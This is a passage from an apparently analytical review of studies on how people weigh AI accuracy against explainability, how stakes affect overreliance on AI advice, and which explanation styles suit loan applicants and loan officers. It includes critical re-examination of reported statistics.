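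So the conditions that made people want explanations more also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy. Both can happen if higher stakes raise the value of accuracy by more than the value of an explanation. For example, if the value of an explanation rises from 3 to 4 and the value of accuracy rises from 4 to 6, people want both more, but accuracy's lead grows from 1 to 2. The result is also an average of widely varying answers. Many participants must have leaned towards explainability, even though the far end of that side offered a system that was "not at all accurate".

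Each participant in this study saw all four versions of each decision, which made the differences in stakes easy to notice. In the next study, each of 1,344 Americans saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. Accuracy still scored 0.32 points higher, but the effect of stakes fell from 0.42 to 0.28 points and that of scarcity from 0.30 to 0.15. In standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), the effect of stakes fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects in the larger study extremely small.

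The effects of stakes may be somewhat larger than that. In the experiment with 84 people, the researchers report a *d* of 0.33 for the difference of 0.85 points. By the usual formula, that implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. In the two slider studies, the published averages and test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The effects would then be about 0.30 and 0.20 standard deviations, which is small but not negligible, and the drop between them would be a third instead of a half.

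The smaller effect suggests that people pay less attention to stakes when nobody points them out. Even in the larger study, the text mentioned that the flu could be mild or deadly. When the researchers removed such hints in a further experiment, stakes still had a significant effect but scarcity did not. A loan applicant is in a similar position because she receives one decision rather than four versions to compare.

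There are other possible explanations. People who read only about a deadly flu have no milder case to compare it with, so they may care more than their ratings show. The two studies also recruited participants from different websites, almost two years apart. More importantly, Nussberger and colleagues used separate groups only for the trade-off. In their studies of how much people want explanations, every participant rated both high-stakes and low-stakes cases, and the effect of stakes might also shrink there if each person saw only one.

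The researchers concede that describing a more accurate system as making "fewer mistakes" might also have inflated the value participants placed on accuracy in the trade-off. This wording might even have increased the effect of stakes, since a mistake sounds worse when the flu is deadly.

*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) tested a similar difference in wording by asking 468 people to choose a system for an organisation to use. Some read how often each system was right, and others read how often it was wrong. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 23% higher with the error wording, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The objection therefore has little support so far, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

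### How much accuracy people would give up

No hospital or bank faces the choice on the slider, because nobody would buy a system that was "not at all accurate". Other studies offered more realistic options, and their results differ widely.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, organised two citizens' juries in England. Over five days, 36 members of the public heard expert witnesses, discussed the question and voted. They could choose a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that matched the experts, or an unexplained one that outperformed them. Hunsicker and colleagues offered three similar options, with accuracies of 75%, 85% and 95%.

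For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. In one question, they asked patients to choose between a highly accurate system whose reasoning the patients could follow and a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not.

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) used a method called conjoint analysis. They had 596 people in Singapore choose repeatedly between hypothetical hospital systems that differed in six features, then calculated how much each feature influenced the choices.

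| Study | Most explainable option | Most accurate option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Veer and colleagues | Less accurate than human experts | More accurate than human experts | 86% (stroke) and 92% (kidney transplants) chose the most accurate system |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 75% accurate | 95% accurate | About a third chose each of the three systems |
| Busch and colleagues | Highly accurate | More accurate still | 70% chose the explainable system |
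| Toh and colleagues | At worst as good as a doctor | Much better than a doctor | Explainability had about three times the influence of accuracy (27.7% against roughly 9%) |

Differences in what people had to give up for an explanation account for much of the disagreement. The jurors could have a full explanation only if they accepted worse decisions than a human expert would make, whereas the patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues could have both an explanation and high accuracy. In Singapore, no system was worse than a doctor, so people could insist on an explanation without risking worse care than they were used to. The percentages in a conjoint analysis also depend on the range of options, so explainability would probably have had less influence if some systems had been much worse than doctors.

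The accuracy lost by requiring an explanation cannot account for all the differences, because the jurors voted very differently on other decisions with the same three options. Only 25% chose the most accurate system for recruitment and 22% for criminal justice, where the fully explained system got the most votes. All four decisions can change a person's life, so differences in stakes are unlikely to have caused such a gap.

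Hunsicker and colleagues found the same pattern, but it was much weaker. All four of their settings were also high-stakes, but participants favoured accuracy more when choosing a system to diagnose an eye disease than when choosing one for credit scoring, hiring or criminal justice. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 41% of participants who read error rates and did not have to justify their choice would choose the most accurate system for the diagnosis, compared with 27% for credit scoring. The setting and the other two factors in the experiment together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices.

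Specialist knowledge may partly explain why medicine differs from other fields. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people expect not to understand a medical explanation or be able to act on it, so they see little point in paying for one. Nussberger and colleagues found tentative support for this idea, because people favoured accuracy more when they thought a decision would require more expertise from a human.

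### A safeguard or a value in itself

Two motives could explain the finding that people want explanations but then give them up for accuracy. People may want an explanation so that someone can check that the decision is right, in which case it makes sense to give it up for a system that is right more often. Or they may value understanding for its own sake but consider accuracy more important when lives or scarce resources are at risk.

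Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 Americans to rate how important explainability was for systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and the average was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level. Checking for errors therefore cannot be the only reason people want explanations. If it were, the ratings should have fallen much more, because a system that is wrong 40% of the time needs far more checking than one that is wrong 10% of the time.

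But the jurors' answers suggest that people don't value explanations purely for their own sake. If they did, an explanation should matter about as much for a stroke patient as for a job applicant. Only 28% of jurors thought it at least fairly important for a stroke patient to receive one, and 36% for someone awaiting a kidney, compared with 67% for a job applicant and 72% for someone facing a criminal justice decision. The question did not mention accuracy, but the jurors had spent days discussing the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, which may have influenced their answers.

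The jurors' reasons suggest that they valued explanations for what people could do with them. One jury group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner only needs to know that she has won. Jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that explanations would help humans find and correct bias in the system.

I would therefore still interpret explanations as a safeguard, but in a broader sense. An explanation can help people detect unfairness, contest a decision or do better next time, and a system that is right 90% of the time can still be unfair to the people in the other 10% of cases. This would explain why accuracy made so little difference to the ratings, and why scarcity made people want an explanation more. But when people have to choose between accuracy and an explanation, accuracy may seem to protect them more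 directly, especially if they don't expect to be able to use the explanation.

Not everyone wants explanations for either reason. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between medical, financial and educational AI systems that differed on eleven ethical principles. Transparency, which includes explainability, was among the three most valued principles overall, along with privacy and fairness. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

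### Patients and observers

People's preference between accuracy and explainability also depends on the role they imagine themselves in. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Krügel (2026), in *Ensuring Value-Based Patient Autonomy*, asked people to judge medical AI systems as a neutral observer, an affected patient or a physician using the system. Those who imagined being the patient favoured accuracy over explainability more strongly than the observers did. *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, by Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that the patient group also favoured accuracy more strongly than those who imagined being the physician.

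In an exploratory experiment, Nussberger and colleagues compared the perspectives of a patient and of the person responsible for the decision, and found no difference in how important explainability was. They did not ask how much accuracy people would give up for it. Patients and physicians may differ on that even if they want explanations equally, because a physician has to justify a diagnosis to colleagues and to the patient, whereas the patient bears the harm if it is wrong.

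Bodenschatz and colleagues worry that the people who lead public debates about AI are mostly observers, and may therefore demand more explainability than patients would choose for themselves. But their participants only imagined being patients. Most of the hospital patients who answered Busch and colleagues' question chose the explainable system, but that system was highly accurate, so their answers don't show whether they would accept a less reliable diagnosis in return for an explanation.

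## What higher stakes do to effort and reliance on AI advice

People say explanations matter more to them when the stakes are higher, but they may not check AI advice more carefully, because someone can want an explanation and then barely read it. Researchers have studied how carefully people check advice by changing how much participants can win or lose and counting how often they follow wrong advice.

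### When checking is worth the effort

People would expect higher stakes to reduce overreliance on AI advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory that supports this prediction. It argues that people choose, often without noticing, whether to check the advice, whereas other researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Checking takes time and mental effort, and it improves the decision only when the advice is wrong. People should therefore check more when a correct answer is worth more or when checking becomes easier.

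The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in smaller ones, which people could solve more easily by themselves. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation.

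To test the effect of stakes, one experiment had 114 people solve the largest mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. A rough calculation shows why the bonus should matter. The AI was wrong about one maze in four, so if checking always reveals the right exit, it adds 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 cents to the expected bonus for a one-cent maze and 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 cents for a 50-cent maze, compared with accepting the AI's answer. The base pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. A participant who valued her time at that rate would check a 50-cent maze for at most a little over half a minute, and a one-cent maze for less than a second.

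Participants followed wrong advice less often for 50 cents than for one cent, but highlighting the route, which made the advice easy to check, had a much larger effect. If the published estimates are logarithms of odds, as they appear to be, the odds of following wrong advice were about 2.5 times as high for one cent as for 50, and about 12 times as high without the highlighted route as with it.

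This result may not carry over elsewhere. Each participant worked for both bonuses, which made the difference in pay hard to miss, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they have not tested their theory where a mistake does serious harm. They also began two studies of similar predictions with a reading task but stopped early because the effects looked small, and they did not report the numbers. The evidence therefore comes from a task that suits the theory unusually well, since few real explanations show an error as plainly as a line through a wall.

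### An invented bone disease

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, also expected higher stakes to reduce overreliance, but found the opposite. Participants judged whether imaginary creatures made of eight blocks had an invented disease, "Osteocuboid Degeneration". A creature had the disease if its "X-ray" showed at least two symptoms from a list. The task resembled a specialist's work, but the participants were laypeople who had learned the symptoms from a short tutorial.

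Johnson randomly assigned 52 participants to low or raised stakes, in conditions that differed in several ways. Participants diagnosed the same 40 X-rays twice, first on their own and then in a different order with suggestions from an AI system. The system was right about 28 X-rays and wrong about 12.

| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
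| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy below which nothing was left of it | 60% | 75% |
| Description of the disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment and a warning on the screen |

The bonus rules gave the raised-stakes group more reason not to copy the AI. Someone who accepted every suggestion would be right 70% of the time, which would earn nothing at raised stakes but about £1.00 at low stakes, if the bonus shrank evenly between the two thresholds. Johnson paid everyone £4.50, but participants learned this only at the end.

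With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group, but was no more accurate. It also followed the AI's wrong advice more often, with an effect size (*r*) of 0.27, which Johnson describes as small to medium. Overreliance could rise without a visible drop in accuracy because the AI was wrong about only 12 X-rays. Following its advice on one more of those X-rays lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and accepting its correct advice slightly more often could offset that.

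The evidence that overreliance increased is weak. With 52 people, an *r* of 0.27 only just reaches statistical significance, and overreliance was the only one of three performance measures on which the groups differed. The measure also counts mistakes that participants would have made without the AI. Johnson's stricter measure covers only X-rays that a participant had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI then got wrong. The median participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases at low stakes and 33% at raised stakes, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.054).

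The finding that decisions took longer is also less certain than it seems. Johnson reports a significant difference of 0.44 standard deviations, but by the usual formula a difference of that size between groups of 24 and 28 gives a *p* of about 0.12. Either the reported size or the reported significance is probably wrong.

Still, an experiment without AI makes the pattern more believable. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that are known to mislead people. Some could earn $1.30 and others $130, more than their typical monthly income. Students offered the larger sum took about 40% longer to respond, but in five of the six tasks they did not make significantly fewer errors. Enke and colleagues suggest that many students did not know how to approach the problems, so trying harder could not help. Similarly, Johnson's participants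 may not have known how to tell whether a block in an X-ray was out of place, so looking longer would have helped little.

### Whether the extra time helped

Johnson also examined whether people resisted wrong advice better when they took longer. At low stakes, one standard deviation more decision time multiplied the odds of rightly keeping one's own answer by 3.09. For example, a 42% chance of keeping it would become 69%.

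At raised stakes, the effect of time (3.09) has to be multiplied by the interaction between time and stakes (0.32). The result is 0.99, which means extra time made practically no difference. Someone with a 33% chance of keeping the right answer would still have a 33% chance after thinking for longer.

Johnson's summary makes a stronger claim, that participants were "increasingly deferring to incorrect AI advice as decision time increased". For that to be true, the product of the two odds ratios, 3.09 and 0.32, would have to be clearly below 1, but it is about 1. The ratios show only that extra time stopped helping, and even this is imprecise. The 95% interval is about 1 to 7 for the first ratio and 0.13 to 0.78 for the second.

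Even at low stakes, people who took longer to decide kept their own answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the participant had been wrong and the AI was right, an extra standard deviation of decision time was associated with 42% lower odds of accepting the correction. Johnson measured decision times but did not assign them, so people may have taken longer because they disagreed with the AI.

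The raised-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so it couldn't have been any higher in the raised-stakes group. If the groups did feel differently, the cause could have been the money, the stricter target, the frightening description or the warning, because Johnson changed all of them together. Some participants may also have thought they couldn't reach 90% accuracy. Participants saw only the AI's diagnosis, without an explanation, so we don't know whether a good explanation would have made the extra time useful.

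### Saying "I don't know"

Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis, whereas a loan officer with doubts can often ask for more documents before deciding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible delegation. In two experiments with no money at stake, access to the model cut the share of questions that people declined from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%.

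The other three experiments, with 2,508 people, varied both the stakes and access to AI advice. With stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing. Participants could win or lose up to 60 cents, more than their base pay of 30 pence. The table shows how the results changed with stakes.

| Experiment | AI advice | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
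|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once | No | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| | Yes | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| Advice on request, stakes repeated at every question | No | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| | Yes | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, stakes repeated at every question | No | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| | Yes | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Higher stakes made participants with AI advice more accurate in all three experiments. These participants also declined more often, but only when the researchers reminded them of the stakes at every question. Without advice, higher stakes clearly made participants decline more often in one experiment and made them more accurate in another.

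Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on declining. They found no sign of this, as stakes raised the rate of declining by a similar number of percentage points with and without advice. The proportional increase was larger with advice, where the rate rose fourfold, from 2% to 8%. But participants with advice and money at stake still declined far less often than participants with neither.

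Stakes seem to have improved accuracy by making people less willing to follow the AI. When advice was available on request, participants with money at stake asked for it less often, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. Accuracy also rose when the advice appeared automatically, so some people must have rejected suggestions they had already seen. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, but this was probably not the main reason for the improvement, because stakes did not consistently raise accuracy among people without AI advice.

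The improvement was far too small to make up for the bad advice. When the researchers repeated the stakes at every question and gave advice only on request, people without AI access got 27% of the questions right, got 32% wrong and declined 41%, losing an average of half a cent per question. Those with access got 16% right, got 76% wrong and declined 8%, losing an average of six cents. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and the AI's suggestions probably made people think theirs were. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to advice raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100 without stakes and from 38 to 74 with stakes.

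### Whether these results agree

Participants in both studies still often overrelied on AI advice when the stakes were higher. Johnson's participants followed wrong advice more often as the stakes rose, while participants in the film experiments apparently followed it less often.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a result closer to that of the film experiments. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that was right on some problems and wrong on others. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected the wrong answers they got from the chatbot 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. But Shaw and Nave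 did not test pay without feedback, and the feedback alone could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes.

Together with the maze experiment, these studies tested more than 3,000 people, compared with 52 in Johnson's study, so their conclusion that small payments for accuracy reduce overreliance somewhat is better supported. However, none of the participants was a clinician with a real patient, and a payment of a few cents may not affect people's judgement the way a risk to a patient's life would.

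The disagreement might also be real, because some tasks are easier to check than others. Someone who remembers the turtle can reject a wrong colour at once, and someone with enough patience can solve a maze. Johnson's X-rays were harder to judge, and Johnson suggests that participants who could not verify their own diagnoses deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. This would fit the cost-benefit account, since people who have no workable way to check cannot check more when the stakes rise, and can only decide whether to trust themselves or the AI.

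Higher stakes may also make some people avoid AI altogether. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that people avoided algorithms more often when a decision had more serious consequences. This doesn't contradict Johnson's result, because Johnson's participants could not turn the AI off. But the decisions differed in subject matter as well as seriousness. A follow-up, *When it really matters* (2024), acknowledges that people may simply dislike self-driving cars or dating platforms, whatever the consequences.

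### Testing stakes and explanation style together

None of these experiments shows whether higher stakes change which explanation style helps people most. The maze experiment came closest, because half of its participants saw the highlighted route and everyone worked for both bonuses. But Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed the bonus and the explanation separately and did not report whether the explanation helped more when the bonus was larger.

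Their account suggests that higher stakes should matter most when checking an explanation takes a moderate amount of effort. In the earlier calculation, checking a maze was worth 0.25 cents at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. If an explanation makes errors obvious at a glance, people will check even for the low bonus, and higher stakes will add little. In another of the maze experiments, the AI's route turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this never followed wrong advice, so higher stakes could not have improved their results. If checking takes more effort than 12.5 cents is worth to people, they will skip it at both bonuses. A complete explanation of a loan decision perhaps falls between these extremes, since it takes effort to read but may contain what a careful reader needs to find a mistake.

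A direct test could have laypeople play loan officers. They would judge the same applications first alone and then with advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong. The experimenter would randomly assign each person to low or high stakes, and to either no explanation or one explanation style, such as complete, counterfactual or feature-based. Everything else about the loans would stay the same, following the proposal in *When it really matters* to compare situations that differ only in how severe the consequences are.

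The experimenter would also need to separate the effect of pay from the effect of the imagined stakes. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) review 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and warn that pay can become participants' main motive, rather than the imagined importance of the decision. One group could therefore earn a larger bonus per correct decision, while another reads that the applicant will lose her home if she is wrongly refused. The accuracy needed to earn the bonus should be the same for everyone, and a question about perceived stakes should have enough points on its scale to show differences.

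Accuracy alone would be too crude an outcome measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separately counts how often people follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice and override wrong advice. These counts would show whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong or only makes them more likely to override both, as extra time seems to have done at low stakes in Johnson's study. Letting participants refer an application to a colleague would also show whether they know when not to decide themselves.

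Such a test needs many more people than Johnson had. Suppose an explanation reduces overreliance by 10 percentage points at low stakes and 20 at high stakes, and overreliance varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points. The experimenter would need about 196 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference between these effects. Comparing one style of explanation with no explanation at two levels of stakes takes four groups, or 784 people, and each further style adds two groups, or 392 people.

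If Johnson's interpretation is right, higher stakes should increase overreliance among people who have no explanation and cannot check the advice, but reduce it among people whose explanation lets them check it. Finding both effects would be the most informative result. If higher stakes reduced overreliance in every group, the increase in Johnson's experiment would more likely be due to chance or to the unusually strict target.

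## Loans: refused applicants and the people who decide

Refused applicants and loan officers need different things from an explanation, and researchers have mostly studied the two groups separately, using different explanations and asking different questions. Comparing the results for the two groups still avoids one problem with the earlier comparisons, because the subject matter is lending in both cases.

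### Good news, bad news and the size of the loan

The survey with the refused-loan scenario could not show whether people liked counterfactuals because the stakes were high or because the news was bad. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, by Yanou Ramon, Tom Vermeire and colleagues, reports two older experiments that varied the stakes and the outcome separately. Participants repeatedly chose between two explanations of the same decision. One was always a counterfactual, and the other was a simple feature-based explanation that ranked the factors that had counted most. A one-sided ranking listed only factors that supported the decision, and a two-sided ranking also listed factors against it. Each explanation named three or six factors.

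In the first experiment, 216 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged explanations of targeted advertisements and refused loans. They clearly preferred one-sided rankings to counterfactuals for the advertisements, but did not clearly prefer any format for the loans.

The second experiment covered only loans, because advertisements and refused loans differ in many ways. Each of the 960 participants read about loans that a bank had either approved or refused, and that were either small (up to $2,500 for a laptop) or large (a mortgage of $100,000 or more). In the researchers' statistical model, each feature of an explanation has a score, and raising *e* to the power of the difference between two scores gives the odds of choosing one over the other. For approved laptop loans, the counterfactual scored −0.917 and the two-sided ranking 0.873, so the odds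 of choosing the counterfactual were *e* to the power of −1.79, or 0.17, which is a probability of about 14%. The table gives the same calculation for all four groups, assuming a person with average preferences and two explanations that are otherwise alike.

| Decision | Chance of choosing a counterfactual over a two-sided ranking | Chance of choosing six factors over three |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop loan approved | 14% | 68% |
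| Mortgage approved | 17% | 67% |
| Laptop loan refused | 43% | 52% |
| Mortgage refused | 51% | 64% |

Whether the bank approved the loan mattered far more than the size of the loan. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this from research showing that people prefer to think about positive information. A counterfactual describes how an approved applicant could have been refused, or how a refused applicant could have been approved.

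A refusal seems to have removed people's dislike of counterfactuals, but it did not make them prefer counterfactuals to the rankings. People preferred six factors to three for a refused mortgage but not for a refused laptop loan, so the size of the loan may have affected how much detail they wanted. The margins of error for those two results overlap slightly, so the evidence for this is weak.

The format results may also depend on how the explanations were presented. The rankings were charts with numbers, while the counterfactuals were sentences with a double negative, and clearer sentences might have done better. Participants also chose on behalf of a named customer, so their answers partly reflect what they thought someone else would want.

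### Telling applicants what to do

A counterfactual explanation gives an applicant a target but no way of reaching it. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, proposed adding advice on how to reach it. In one of their invented examples, Evan earns $30,000 and is refused a loan of $12,500, which the bank would have approved if he had earned more than $42,000. A plain counterfactual gives only that income threshold, while a directive explanation adds either a general kind of action or a specific one, such as finding a second job.

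Singh and colleagues treat the search for good advice as a planning problem, which starts from the applicant's present file and aims for one that the AI system would approve. Each possible action takes some time or effort and has some probability of bringing the applicant closer to that goal. A promotion might take Evan little effort but be unlikely to happen, whereas a second job might be easy to find but take up all his evenings. The best advice depends on these demands and probabilities, and on how much Evan minds losing his evenings. For their experiment, however, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, drawing on a prototype of this method and on financial advice websites.

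In one experiment, 54 Mechanical Turk workers played a loan officer who has to tell customers about the decision. The results therefore show what people would choose to tell an applicant, which may differ from what they would want to hear as applicants themselves. For each of 15 loans, nine of which the bank had refused, participants ranked a plain counterfactual, general advice and specific advice. The researchers padded the plain counterfactuals with background information so that all three explanations were about the same length. Participants ranked specific advice first in 49% of cases, general advice in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%, and they ranked the plain counterfactual last in 52%.

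Evan's refusal was an exception, one of the four loan cases for which the plain counterfactual did best. Participants called the advice to earn more money condescending or impolite, and one wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done." The researchers note that the same advice is common on financial websites. People may accept it when they have looked for it but resent it from a bank that has just refused them.

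In the other three cases where the plain version did best, the bank had approved the loan. Some participants thought the customer would like to know how close she had come to a refusal, so that she could stay within the limit. This is a sensible use of a counterfactual after an approval, though Ramon and colleagues' results suggest most people would still prefer a ranking.

### Which changes applicants would make

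There are usually many ways to turn a refusal into an approval, and the software has to pick one. Most methods pick the one with the smallest total change, which they calculate by dividing the change in each factor by that factor's range and adding up the results. Suppose incomes range from $10,000 to $500,000 and credit scores from 300 to 850. A $49,000 rise in income and a 55-point rise in credit score then both count as 0.1, though few applicants would find them equally hard to achieve.

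In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested whether personal weights would work better. Each weight represents how hard a person finds it to change a factor, and is multiplied by the size of the change. In a pilot study with 20 participants, the researchers used the same weights for everyone, and participants chose the option those weights favoured only 36% of the time. The participants disagreed too much about which factors were hard to change for any common weights to fit. One considered the credit score the second easiest of five factors to change, while another considered it the hardest.

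In the main study, 41 people each took part in two video interviews of about an hour. Choudhury and colleagues recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. In the first interview, participants imagined 25 refusals and chose between two possible changes each time. The researchers calculated each person's weights from these choices. In the second interview, participants chose between the smallest change and the change their own weights favoured, and they picked the latter 80% of the time.

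Participants would also accept only so much change. The interviewers gradually increased the change a participant had accepted until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant would not aim for a credit score above 780 because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, which would have meant changing jobs. In 337 of 369 comparisons, participants found at most one of the two original options acceptable. A bank that sends each refused applicant a single counterfactual may therefore often suggest a change the applicant won't attempt.

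Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether precise figures overload people. Participants chose between exact and rounded versions of the same change, such as raising a monthly income from $5,000 to $5,257.29 or to $5,500. They chose the rounded version in 50.6% of cases, so they showed no clear preference. The researchers suggest that five factors may not have been enough to overload anyone, or that rounding does not help people who are overloaded.

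The design allows another explanation, because rounding sometimes made the required change larger and sometimes smaller. If the researchers rounded up as often as down, someone who always picked the easier target would choose the rounded figure about half the time, even if she found round numbers much easier to read. Participants' comments suggest that they did judge the targets by how hard they were to meet. One wanted "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". The test therefore shows that people care more about what they have to do than about how neatly a bank writes it, but it provides little evidence about cognitive load, which the researchers did not measure. A better test would keep the target the same and vary only the presentation.

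### "Even if" explanations with a reason

An explanation can also describe a change that would have made no difference, which researchers call a semi-factual or "even if" explanation. In an example from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026), Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a $20,000 loan. The bank could tell him that it would have approved him even if he had asked for $65,000. A bank might also tell a refused applicant that it would have turned her down even if she had asked for only $10,000.

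Aryal and Keane's method adds the reason such a large change would not matter. For Mark, it raises the loan amount in steps from $20,000 to $65,000 and uses SHAP to calculate how much each factor supports approval at each step. As the loan amount rises, it supports approval less and his credit score supports it more, even though the score stays at 550. The method picks the factor whose support grows most, so the fuller explanation is that Mark could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair.

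The researchers showed people both versions and asked which would be more useful feedback for the customer. People chose the fuller version 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% of the time for refused ones. But only 15 people took part, each judging 32 loans. Each percentage comes from 240 choices, and two or three people with strong preferences could have shifted it considerably.

The fuller version contained everything in the shorter one, so people could have rejected it only because they preferred brevity. Its larger lead after refusals makes sense, because an applicant who learns that even $10,000 was out of reach doesn't know what to work on until the bank names the obstacle. But Aryal and Keane report no test of the difference between 69% and 80%, so it could be due to chance.

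The result fits the preference for six factors over three in Ramon and colleagues' experiments, and the high ratings for complete explanations in the survey of six decisions. People seem willing to read somewhat more if the extra text answers an obvious question. But no one in these four studies was judging a decision about their own loan, and a person who needs the money may be either more or less patient with reading.

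### Playing the loan officer

Cau and Spano studied the other side of the desk. They divided 288 people into six groups. One group decided on loans without any AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all this and an explanation, which was one of the following:

- three similar applicants, with the AI's decision on each (case-based)
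- a bar chart of how much each factor counted (feature-based)
- an "if–then" rule that the applicant met
- a table of three altered versions of the applicant who would have had the opposite result (counterfactual)

Participants practised on eight loan applications, learning the right answer after each, and then decided on eight more for a bonus of 12 pence per right answer. An answer was right if it matched the accept or reject label in a public dataset of 614 applications, so the experiment did not measure whether participants could predict repayment. Participants had little experience approving loans, rating it 1.8 out of 5 on average.

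The task was hard, partly because Cau and Spano deliberately included three loans, out of eight, on which the AI was wrong. By their figures for the individual loans, participants with AI advice got about 52% right, although copying the AI every time would have given them 62.5%. They followed 77% of its wrong recommendations and overruled 31% of its right ones. High stated confidence more than tripled the odds that participants would agree with the AI, and made the decisions feel easier. On one loan where the AI was confident but wrong, 85% followed it.

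Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy and feature-based explanations did not, but their results give little evidence of a difference between the two. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 1.5 and feature-based explanations by 1.4, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 60% and 58% respectively. Because they were testing several hypotheses, Cau and Spano had decided in advance to accept only *p*-values below 0.01, and neither result qualified (0.015 for counterfactuals and 0.035 for feature-based explanations).

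An unplanned follow-up analysis estimated the effect of counterfactuals separately for loans on which the AI was right and loans on which it was wrong. The published estimates suggest that the loans it got wrong are the baseline in the statistical model. If so, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision on those loans by about 2.4, which would raise a 20% chance of catching the AI's mistake to 37%. On loans the AI got right, the estimates cancel out almost exactly, so counterfactuals made practically no difference to accuracy. Counterfactuals would then help by reducing overreliance on the AI.

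The result for cognitive load needs similar care. Participants rated how easy each decision felt on a seven-point scale. The ease of loans on which the AI was right, relative to loans on which it was wrong, was about half a point higher with counterfactuals than without. Cau and Spano write that counterfactuals made decisions easier when the AI was right, but the same result could arise if counterfactuals made decisions harder when the AI was wrong. That would fit the accuracy results, since a participant who notices that something is wrong has more to think about.

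At the end, participants rated how easy the explanations were to understand. They rated counterfactuals significantly lower than bar charts, but not significantly lower than the other two styles. Cau and Spano suspect that bar charts can make people overestimate how well they understand a decision.

### Why the same style suits applicants and strains deciders

Counterfactuals can appeal to applicants and still be hard work for loan officers, because the two groups use them for different purposes. An applicant already knows her income and debts. She wants to know what would get her the loan, and a counterfactual shows this directly. She doesn't need to know whether the AI system weighs credit scores sensibly.

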